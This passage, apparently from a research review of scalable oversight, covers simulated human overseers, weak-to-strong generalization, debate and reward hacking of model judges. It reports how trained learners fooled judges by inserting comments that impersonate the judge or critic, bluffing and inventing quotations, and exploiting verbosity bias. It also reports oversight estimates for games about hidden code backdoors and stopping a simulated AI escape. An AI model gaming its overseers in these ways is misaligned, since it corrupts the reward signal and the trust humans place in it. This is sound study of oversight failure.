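Suppose that in permutation powering, the repeated-shuffle task from 2018, the program skips the extra step that odd powers need at random, one time in ten. Nine in ten of its answers about odd powers are still right, so a learner that picks the answer best supported by its training data can learn the correct rule, and its help at the next level will be correct.

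Suppose the program always omits the extra multiplication for odd powers, so every cube it teaches is really a square. The learner builds sixth powers from these wrong cubes and gets fourth powers instead, and the thirteenth power becomes the eighth. At the top of the task's range, 63 rounds of the shuffle become 32. The learner could still agree perfectly with the amplified system, so the agreement score that controlled the 2018 curriculum would not reveal the error.

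Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, derived an exact formula for a simple version of this problem, in which a student fits a linear model to a teacher's answers. The student's expected excess error is

δᵀΣδ + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

Here δ is the teacher's systematic error, Σ describes how the inputs vary together, τ² is the variance of the teacher's random error, d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training examples. More examples shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. With ten inputs, τ² = 1 and a first term of 0.05, the total falls from 0.15 at 111 examples to 0.06 at 1,011, and it cannot fall below 0.05.

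The formula assumes normally distributed inputs, but Sudjianto and Burakov saw the same pattern in 231,521 real credit card complaints. The models predicted which complaints ended in a payment to the customer. A student trained on another model's predictions had the same decision cost as that model, while a student trained on the actual outcomes had a decision cost 8% lower.

Neural networks behave in a broadly similar way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and also on correct labels with just enough flipped to match a weak model's error rate. When the flips were random, the strong model often kept improving throughout training. When the flips were on the longest prompts, it soon learned to reproduce the errors. With labels from a real weak model, it often improved at first and then began to copy the weak model's mistakes.

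The researchers also tested what happens when the strong model can easily copy the weak model, by adding the weak model's verdict to every prompt. Training then recovered only 0.2% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with about 20% in ordinary training. They were concerned that a superhuman model might predict human judgments well enough to copy them in a similar way.

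A student can also be too simple to copy a mistake. Sudjianto and Burakov show that if the student's inputs leave out some of the information the teacher's bias depends on, part of the bias turns into noise, which more data can average out. Li and Cai (2026) prove more generally in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for linear learners, the value of a set of supervisors depends on their errors after those errors have passed through the student's learning process, and the raw errors alone may not determine it. When an experimenter writes a 10% error rate into a script, the most important choice is therefore which questions get the wrong answers.

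### Scripted irrational teachers

Researchers who train simulated robots from preferences have used scripted mistakes for years. In these experiments, a teacher compares two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. A model learns a reward function from these choices, and the robot trains to maximise it. Early studies often used a script that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added five scripts that don't always do this.

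| Teacher | What the script does | Does asking again give new information? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Usually picks the better clip, but is less reliable when the two are close | Yes |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is | Yes |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | No |
| Skipping | Declines to compare two clips that are both poor | No |
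| Indifferent | Calls a tie when the clips are nearly equal | No |

The noisy teacher prefers clip 1 with probability exp(βR₁) / (exp(βR₁) + exp(βR₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the clips' total rewards and β sets how rational the teacher is. With β = 1, the teacher chooses between clips of equal reward at random and prefers a clip whose total reward is higher by 2 88% of the time. The short-sighted teacher discounts rewards by 10% for each step before the end of the clip, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for about a third of its full value.

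The two training methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the skipping and indifferent teachers, but often poorly with the noisy and mistaken ones. On the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, skips and ties were more useful than perfect answers, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips exaggerates a trivial difference. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that the noisy teacher is unbiased and errs mostly on close comparisons, while the mistaken one also gets obvious cases wrong, producing labels inconsistent with any reward function.

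Lee and colleagues changed one thing at a time to isolate its effect, and acknowledged that perhaps no single script matches a real person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five scripts to test robustness.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the mistakes depend on the content of the clips. One of their teachers errs more when two clips look alike, and another when the robot's joints apply very different amounts of force. They corrupted between 10% and 40% of the labels and tested a leading method for filtering out bad labels, designed for uniformly random errors. In some settings the filter did much worse than with random errors, and in most settings methods with no filter did better. On one walking task, however, it handled the force-related mistakes better than random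 ones.

Li and colleagues also found that language models used as teachers made errors that resembled these content-related mistakes. They suggest that people's errors do too, which is plausible, but their experiments used only scripts and models.

### Why AlpacaFarm needed a noisier simulator

Random errors can still do lasting damage when data is limited. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator for training chatbots from human preferences, with language models in place of the human annotators. Judgments from a single prompt to GPT-4, then a leading model, matched people's judgments about as often as people's matched one another's, so by that measure it was a good substitute.

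However, the GPT-4 simulator failed to reproduce an important effect. When the researchers trained chatbots on real human preferences, quality rose at first and then fell as the learned reward kept rising. With GPT-4's preferences, quality did not fall. A researcher using that simulator would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer than it was.

Dubois and colleagues then made the simulator less consistent by using 13 simulated annotators, with different models and prompts, and flipping a quarter of the preferences at random. On their measure of variability, the noisy simulator scored 0.43, compared with 0.35 for people and 0.1 for GPT-4 alone. The decline in quality then appeared. It was strongest with both changes, but random flips alone also seemed to produce it.

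This is consistent with random errors averaging out, because averaging them out takes enough data. The researchers had preferences on only 10,000 instructions, so some of the noise became fixed errors in the reward model. The chatbot trained against that one reward model and could exploit those errors like any other systematic flaw. In amplification, a random mistake by the overseer could likewise become systematic if the human predictor or a reward model learns it from too few examples.

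The noisy simulator was useful for comparing methods, since its ranking of eleven systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. But GPT-4's consistent preferences, though less realistic, were better for training a chatbot that people would like. Human judges preferred that chatbot's answers to a reference model's 50% of the time, compared with 43% for the chatbot trained on the noisy simulator and 55% for the one trained on human feedback.

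### Fitting the mistakes to real people

Dubois and colleagues chose their 25% flip rate to imitate human inconsistency in general. More recent studies use records from actual annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found systematic inconsistency that leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Flipping answers with equal probability would not reproduce this directional pattern.

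*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a training method that estimates and accounts for each annotator's reliability. Only one of its two datasets identifies the annotators. For the other, the researchers used each annotation's position in the record as a rough stand-in for the annotator's identity, which may add errors. Consistency is also an imperfect guide to reliability, because an annotator can consistently make the same mistake.

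The gap between scripted and human teachers can vary a lot from task to task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for one method on seven simulated robot tasks, using both kinds of teacher. The average score was 78.6 with the script and 75.5 with people. On one walking task, the score was 108.1 with the script and 90.8 with people, while on a hopping task it was slightly higher with people.

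All of these studies concern ratings or comparisons of finished outputs. To fit a similar model of an amplification overseer, researchers would also need records of people choosing subquestions and combining the answers, and a way to tell which choices were mistakes.

### Mistakes nobody thought to write down

Scripted errors are best suited to measuring how sensitive a system is to a particular mistake and whether a particular remedy helps. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes such an experiment, in which a language model gives clues in a word game and short programs act as overseers, scoring the clues. A "negligent" program fails to check some of the words that a good clue must avoid, and a "biased" one gives some of those words too little weight.

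Reinforcement learning exploited the overseers' flaws. With the negligent overseer, the clues had an average true score of 2.78, but the overseer gave them 4.22. With a flawless overseer, the true score was 3.29. Adding a second model to point out bad words removed the harm from negligence, because the overseer no longer had to search for them. It did not correct the bias, because a biased overseer also misjudges the words that the second model points out.

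The experimenters note that their code completely determined which remedy covered which flaw. They knew which step the negligent overseer skipped and could give that step to another model. With a human overseer, they would first have to find out what the person was missing. Some human mistakes also depend on what the learner has done so far. For example, someone comparing transit designs may stop checking the learner's traffic forecasts after a long run of good ones. A script can include that lapse only if its programmer thinks of it and decides how long the run has to be. A learner that maximises reward can exploit flaws that nobody has listed.

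## How is a language model made to play the human overseer?

Unlike a script, a language model can handle questions in ordinary language and make mistakes that nobody programmed. But its mistakes may not resemble a person's, and a current model often knows more about the task than the person it replaces. Experimenters therefore handicap it, usually in a way that copies one human limitation.

### Weaker, less informed or playing a part

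The most direct handicap is to use a smaller or older model, as Kenton and colleagues did for their mathematics judge. The gap in ability represents the gap between a person and a system that outperforms them. However, the weaker model has usually learned from much the same text as the stronger one, so the two probably share misconceptions. It also has no wishes for the stronger model to misunderstand. If the two differ only in ability, the weaker one does best by always accepting the stronger one's answers.

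In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems, and it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. This can spoil an experiment, because a judge that always accepted the model's answer would have been over 90% accurate without doing any oversight.

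Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 after a model argues for it, and the wrong answer a probability of 0.6 after a model argues for that one. The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. If the judge accepts every argument, both probabilities are 1 and the score is zero. The experimenter has to tell a model to argue for the wrong answer to get the second probability, and the researchers acknowledge that their results depend on how well current models imitate dishonesty on request.

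Another handicap is to withhold information. In debates about a text, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) shows the judge the arguments but not the text. This puts the judge in the position of an overseer with no time to read everything, and it works even when the judge and debater are copies of the same model. The judge still differs from a busy person, who half-remembers the text and skims the arguments. It knows nothing of the text unless the text was in its training data, and it reads the arguments without getting bored. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also give the debater a calculator that the judge doesn't have.

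Researchers can also prompt a capable model to act as someone less capable, or to start from a particular belief, as in the debates run by Carro and colleagues. This method can imitate a particular kind of person, but the model still has the knowledge it is supposed to lack. A client who has never heard of a content delivery network would be puzzled by a question about one, while a model has to pretend to be. When Zhou and colleagues tried GPT-5 and a Claude model as a non-expert client, neither would reply that it didn't know or didn't care, so they used DeepSeek R1 instead.

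### A simulated client with a written intent

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment on specifying websites, the model chooses the questions and the client answers them, so the client only has to supply the values. This reverses the division of labour in amplification.

The model's tree of decisions starts with five branches: the product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements such as security, user experience, and business rules. The model works through the tree one leaf at a time. For a Spanish-language news site, it asked whether the main readers should be professionals, politically active young people or the general public. The reply ranked professionals first and the general public second, with a confidence of 0.8. After each leaf, the model summarises the answers, adds them to a running record and revises the rest of the tree. Here it dropped a planned discussion of market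 analysis. After the last leaf, a model writes the full specification from the record.

The simulated client's prompt describes an entrepreneur with a strong business vision and roughly a high-school understanding of technology. The client must answer from its requirements document, replying "DontCare" to questions the document doesn't cover and "DontKnow" to questions that are too technical.

The table gives the average share of requirements met over 37 test cases.

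| Model writing the specification | Coding tool that asked nothing | Free dialogue | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement they emphasise is the tree's gain over free dialogue when both used Gemini. Free dialogue is a weak baseline, because it did worse than asking the client nothing with both Gemini and Claude. Compared with asking nothing, the tree gained 19% with Gemini and less than 4% with Claude.

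The overall scores also fit poorly with the scores for the separate branches. With GPT-5, the tree's overall lead over free dialogue is 0.167, but its largest lead in any branch is 0.128. The unweighted average of the five branches is 0.569 for free dialogue and 0.670 for the tree, a gain of 18%, whereas the overall scores give a gain of 33%.

Language models also did most of the other work in the experiment, including writing the requirements documents, breaking them into separate requirements and scoring the specifications. Human annotators checked the requirements used for scoring and found only 0.5% of them unreasonable. To check the scoring, Zhou and colleagues compared three models, whose pairwise agreement was between 0.87 and 0.90. Models can agree with one another and still differ from people, and the appendix gives no human scores for the specifications. Human judges did score some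 of the finished websites, and they also favoured the tree.

The appendix compares the simulated client with people. In 272 cases, annotators read a requirements document and an unfinished dialogue, then answered the next question. They agreed with one another 72.2% of the time. DeepSeek R1 agreed with them 67.7% of the time, and a model fine-tuned for the role did so 70.7% of the time. The human and model figures may not measure the same thing, because Zhou and colleagues scored the models against the answers on which the annotators agreed. DeepSeek R1 therefore apparently missed about a third of the questions on which people gave the same answer. The annotators and the simulator both worked from a document, so the check shows how well a model looks up a client's answer, which is only part of behaving like a client.

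The trial with a real user has the same limitation, because it had no comparison with free dialogue. In ten cases, the hired non-expert answered GPT-5's questions based on given requirements. Zhou and colleagues generated a draft specification after every three leaves, and the drafts came closer to the requirements as the sessions went on. The participant said that the system "enables detailed and in-depth control". But more answers would give any interviewer more to work with, so the improvement is only weak evidence of the tree's value.

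In one published exchange from the trial, the person did something that the simulator's instructions don't provide for. When the model asked how sensitive a website monitor's alerts should be and how to define a slow page, the person replied "recommended" both times, accepting the model's default. The target document in that case called for a command-line tool and access for other programs, but the specification had neither. A client with a high-school grasp of technology would be unlikely to think of them. The document describes a website that already exists, and a non-expert's idea of a website may be quite different.

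Zhou and colleagues also trained a questioning model to get fewer "DontCare" replies from the simulated client. After this training, the score rose from 0.616 to 0.629 with GPT-5 writing the specifications. A real client might say "don't care" out of boredom, but the simulator is instructed to say it only when the document doesn't cover the topic. The reward therefore steers the questions towards what the document contains.

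### Does a person have a finished intent to consult?

Other simulators also assume that users know what they want. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains research assistants to ask about a user's intent, gives its simulated user a list of intents and instructs it to match each question to one of them.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested how much this matters in a shopping task where the simulated user normally discovers its intent gradually. When the user had its full intent from the start, GPT-5.4's reward for committing to a choice rose from 0.98 to 1.22, and it could commit after about eight turns instead of ten. Two Qwen models gained 0.20 and 0.28.

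Zhou and colleagues' simulated client has the full intent from the start, so their scores for both the tree and free dialogue are probably too high. The comparison between the two might be more reliable, though it might understate the tree's value, because seeing a list of options could help a real client work out what they want but can't help a client that already has the full intent.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) simulates a user who discovers what they want during the conversation. At the start, the user has only a few abstract wishes, with more specific ones hidden below them in a tree. If the assistant asks about a hidden wish or offers something that satisfies it, the user can state that wish from then on. Related options that don't satisfy the wish add to a score. When the score passes a random threshold, the wish moves one stage, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered.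 This rule imitates people who learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) changes the user's request from turn to turn. The experimenters take an existing question with a checkable answer, make it the last request, and construct the earlier ones by working backwards.

Both designs fix the user's final intent before the conversation starts, so the experimenters can score the result against it. A real client's final preference may depend on which options came up and in what order. Two sessions with the same client could then end in different specifications without either being wrong. Amplification has to handle this harder case because it relies on the overseer for values.

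### Models that write the decomposition

Early on, experimenters had language models choose subquestions. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on nested arithmetic such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1). The prompt contained ten worked examples that simplified an expression one step at a time. On the simplest expressions, GPT-3 was right 66% of the time when it worked in steps and 15% when it had to answer at once. At three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and 1.6%. Padding the prompt with blank space, which gave the model extra computation but no steps, did not help.

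EleutherAI also used functions defined in terms of other functions, which branch the way questions do in amplification. GPT-3 first listed the values it needed and later combined them. It got 22% right at the first level, 5.7% at the second and 0.9% at the third. When it answered directly, it got 2.8%, 0.6% and 0%. On multiple-choice word problems, where no single procedure fits every question, worked solutions didn't help and GPT-3 stayed near the 20% expected from guessing.

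*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using an early Claude model. In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one continuous text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, that text consists of subquestions and their answers. In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call that leaves out the original question. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed, answers them separately, and then compares the two dates. Factored decomposition is close to an amplified system before any training, with one model as both overseer and learner.

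The researchers wanted to know whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. If the answer depends on the reasoning, planting a mistake in the reasoning should often change the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, a user's wrong suggestion should also rarely change the answer without being mentioned in the reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
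|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on both tests but the least accurate. Missing context may explain part of the lost accuracy. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and asked it again unchanged, where a person would probably have reworded it. The decompositions also depended partly on human skill, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues had built up a set of 14 demonstration questions by adding examples that corrected the failures they saw.

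Later models need much less of this help. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 wrote and revised whole trees of decisions from a short request, but Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the required format so poorly that a smaller model, o4-mini, had to update its trees.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, went further in 2026 and let agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 plan their own research. The agents performed worse with a fixed sequence of steps than without one. Without one, they ran a small test of a doubtful assumption before running a full experiment. The comparison comes from development runs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm it at full scale. Worked steps written by people had let GPT-3 do arithmetic it otherwise couldn't do, but prescribed steps seem to have held these agents back, which is a problem for a method in which a human chooses the steps.

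### Weak models in place of weak supervisors

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* leaves out decomposition and keeps only the gap in ability. Its small model, which learns the task from correct answers before labelling examples for the large one, stands for people supervising a system they can't fully understand. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

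The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 trained GPT-4 as the student, the student typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% with supervisors closer to their own size. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, which is the closest of the three kinds of task to an overseer's job of judging answers.

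The researchers named two differences from human supervision that could make their results too optimistic. They worried that future models will copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also probably seen many of the tasks in its training text, at least indirectly, whereas a future model may never see examples of superhuman work. To test how much this exposure mattered, the researchers had AlexNet, an old image classifier, supervise a vision model trained on unlabeled images. Training recovered between 40% and 60% of the gap, so prior exposure to the task can't explain the whole effect.

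By 2026, researchers were also automating research on this set-up. Wen and colleagues gave it to nine Claude agents, with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 4 billion. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. When the team tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

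On the mathematics and coding datasets, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak supervisor's labels. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and they ran programs to see whether the code worked. A high score obtained in these ways is not evidence of learning from weak supervision, so Wen and colleagues kept these datasets out of the main search and used them only to test whether methods from that search carried over.

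Engels and colleagues tried to measure how the size of the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees affects oversight. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between chatbots' answers. Such ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated d points below an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)). A player rated 400 points lower therefore wins about 9% of games.

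The models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and received a separate rating for each role. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a role stays flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again when more ability no longer helps. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight of a model 400 points stronger would succeed, allowing for a chain of intermediate models that oversee one another. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a backdoor hidden in code, and 9.4% for stopping a simulated AI from escaping. A debate judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time, so the debate estimate is barely better than chance.

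People are hard to place on this scale. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to humans, yet only three of the model overseers caught the example printed in the paper. A person might beat highly rated models at that game and lose to weak ones at another, so a single number can't represent that person's ability as an overseer.

### Do role prompts reproduce the spread of human answers?

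People in the overseer's role would differ in patience, knowledge and willingness to object. The best evidence on whether prompted models differ in the same ways comes from simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. They also had 31 language models play customers in the same tasks, with the same AI service agent.

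The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their details at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made mistakes, they changed course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated the agent too generously afterwards, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

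The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to human users, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The gap was widest in communication style, where people scored 87.4 and none of the leading models scored above 61. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 47 and 67 overall. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Naous and colleagues that also found that better assistants don't make better simulated users.

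Even the score of 76 may overstate how well the simulator covers the range of human behaviour. For each behaviour, the index compares the simulator's overall level, M, with the human level, H, using 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). If people complain in half of their conversations, a simulator that complains in half of its own gets full marks. The human average may combine customers who complain about everything with others who complain about nothing, but the simulator can get full marks without reproducing that variation.

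*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

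The people in these two studies were customers with a task to complete, and none had to split a question or combine answers. But an overseer who gives way after an error would also be bad at judging subanswers. Flipping some replies at random, as Dubois and colleagues did with their simulated annotators, adds disagreement without making any simulated person more stubborn or hurried. An experiment that runs one model under twenty role prompts may therefore test the learner against something closer to one overseer than twenty.

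## What errors do model overseers add when a learner trains against them?

A one-off test of a model overseer uses answers collected beforehand. In training, the learner writes the answers and moves towards whatever earns reward, including wrong answers that the overseer accepts. Suppose an overseer always accepts one kind of bad answer, which makes up one in a thousand of the test answers. This flaw lowers its test accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, but a learner that finds it in training can end up giving that kind of answer every time.

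Researchers call it reward hacking when a learner gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task any better. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will exploit the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. In every set-up they tried, a learner trained only on the judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge.

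Which flaw a learner finds also depends on the learner. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, first taught a small model to give several kinds of bad answer occasionally, then trained it against different model judges. The best predictor of which flaw the learner exploited first was how often it already gave that kind of bad answer, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. A bad answer that the learner gives once in 10,000 attempts and the judge accepts 90% of the time brings far less reward than one given once in 100 attempts and accepted half the time. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor. The learner exploited flaws only on hard problems, where a false answer was often the only kind that received any reward.

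*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between tests and training. The researchers trained small judges to imitate a much larger one. On a fixed test set, judges that reasoned before scoring did only slightly better than judges that scored immediately. In training, learners easily hacked the judges that scored immediately. Learners trained with reasoning judges earned high scores even from the large judge, but they did so by learning to deceive it. The same kind of output also deceived GPT-4.1, the default judge on a public benchmark. This is a problem for Kenton and colleagues' suggestion that research on tasks with no answer key use a more powerful judge, held out of training, as a stand-in for the truth.

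### A learner, a frozen judge and an answer key

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows the process in most detail. The learner was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, and the team held back half of them for validation. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The learner began slightly below that score and soon passed it.

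In the baseline, the learner writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and the reward is the share of votes in favour, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it. The critic's reward is one minus the solver's, here 0.25. A third learner trained on the true answers to provide an approximate upper limit.

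To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge separated correct solutions from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts, and FN the number of correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

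Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.61. The learner then becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and the judge accepts 68 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.95, while the MCC falls to 0.15. Accuracy shows the damage less clearly, dropping only from 84% to 71%, because a judge that accepted every solution would still be right 70% of the time.

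In the baseline run, reward kept rising while MCC fell steadily, and the learner's accuracy rose and then declined. With a critic, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of the training signal | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.11 percentage points to the peak, and the true answers added 4.67. Kenton and colleagues report the ratio (0.0211 / 0.0467), or 45%, as the share of the gap recovered. Their formula differs slightly from the one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which measures from the supervisor's own score. If the gap is measured from the judge's 66.7%, the baseline recovers about 56% of it at its peak and debate about 76%.

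The difference in peaks is small and based on only three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they calculated it as if several attempts at the same problem were independent. They consider the stability after the peak more important. Comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, since only someone with the true answers would know when to stop training.

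### How the learner fooled the judge

The baseline learner began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

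In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The learner got 2⁷ = 128 by treating each of letters 1 to 7 as either still on the pile or not, and assuming that letter 9 arrives next and is typed first. But letter 9 could also be typed between any two of the remaining letters, after all of them, or before lunch. If k of letters 1 to 7 remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The learner's solution included remarks, some under the critic's name, that the logic was sound. The judge retraced the learner's steps and accepted 128.

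The judge may repeat a mistake like this in most of its eight votes, and on other problems too. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, hacking happened faster. They also found that reward from the judge carried over to new problems better than reward from the true answers. Their explanation is that the judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If that is right, the learner might need only a few problems where it can fool the judge to learn a trick that works on almost any problem.

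Two attempts to make the judge's task easier backfired. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Having the learner write short numbered steps for the judge to check one at a time led to a lower peak and more severe hacking later. This second failure is discouraging for amplification, which also depends on giving the overseer small pieces to judge. However, the steps came from the learner, which was trained to get the judge's approval, whereas in amplification the overseer chooses the subquestions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting rules also left the learner less capacity for the mathematics.

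### The critic's long answers

The critic could also hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The judge had a verbosity bias, giving long arguments more credit than they deserved. The solver lost almost regardless of what it wrote, which left it little to learn from, and accuracy collapsed.

Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a word limit, deducting reward in proportion to any excess. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type for emphasis and occasionally dominated the debate.

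A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, and a weak judge needs the most help with subtle errors. The researchers also had to notice the problem before they could address it. They could see accuracy collapse because they had the answers. Someone training a system to compare transit designs would not have the answers and would see only that the critic wins often, which could mean that the designs are bad.

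Even with the limit, the reward shaped the critic more than its instructions did. The default prompt told it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic told to attack. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

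Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then began bluffing and routinely made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy considerably, close to the level the normal judge had reached with a critic alone. However, the solver's replies contained accusations and capital letters as well as mathematics. With the normal judge, adding the reply had made no difference to accuracy.

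A judge can also be too hard to persuade. In a side experiment, the critic earned reward for leading the judge to the true verdict, whichever that was, and it improved only slowly. The same model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so it probably had the knowledge but couldn't get the judge to accept it.

### Why similar experiments came out differently

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and Kenton and colleagues discuss it as the closest comparison. They too trained a model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse during training.

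A learner can improve even as its judge gets worse. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 60% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is now wrong about most correct solutions, but it still rewards 40% of them and only 5% of wrong ones, so training still pushes the solver toward correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to task difficulty. In the other experiment, the Qwen3 model had nearly mastered its problem set before training began, and the judge was already good at telling right solutions from wrong. They think this is why the experimenters artificially weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). This explanation is plausible because when most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find, and inventing some is the easiest way to win more often. On the harder problems, about a quarter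 of the solutions were still wrong at the peak.

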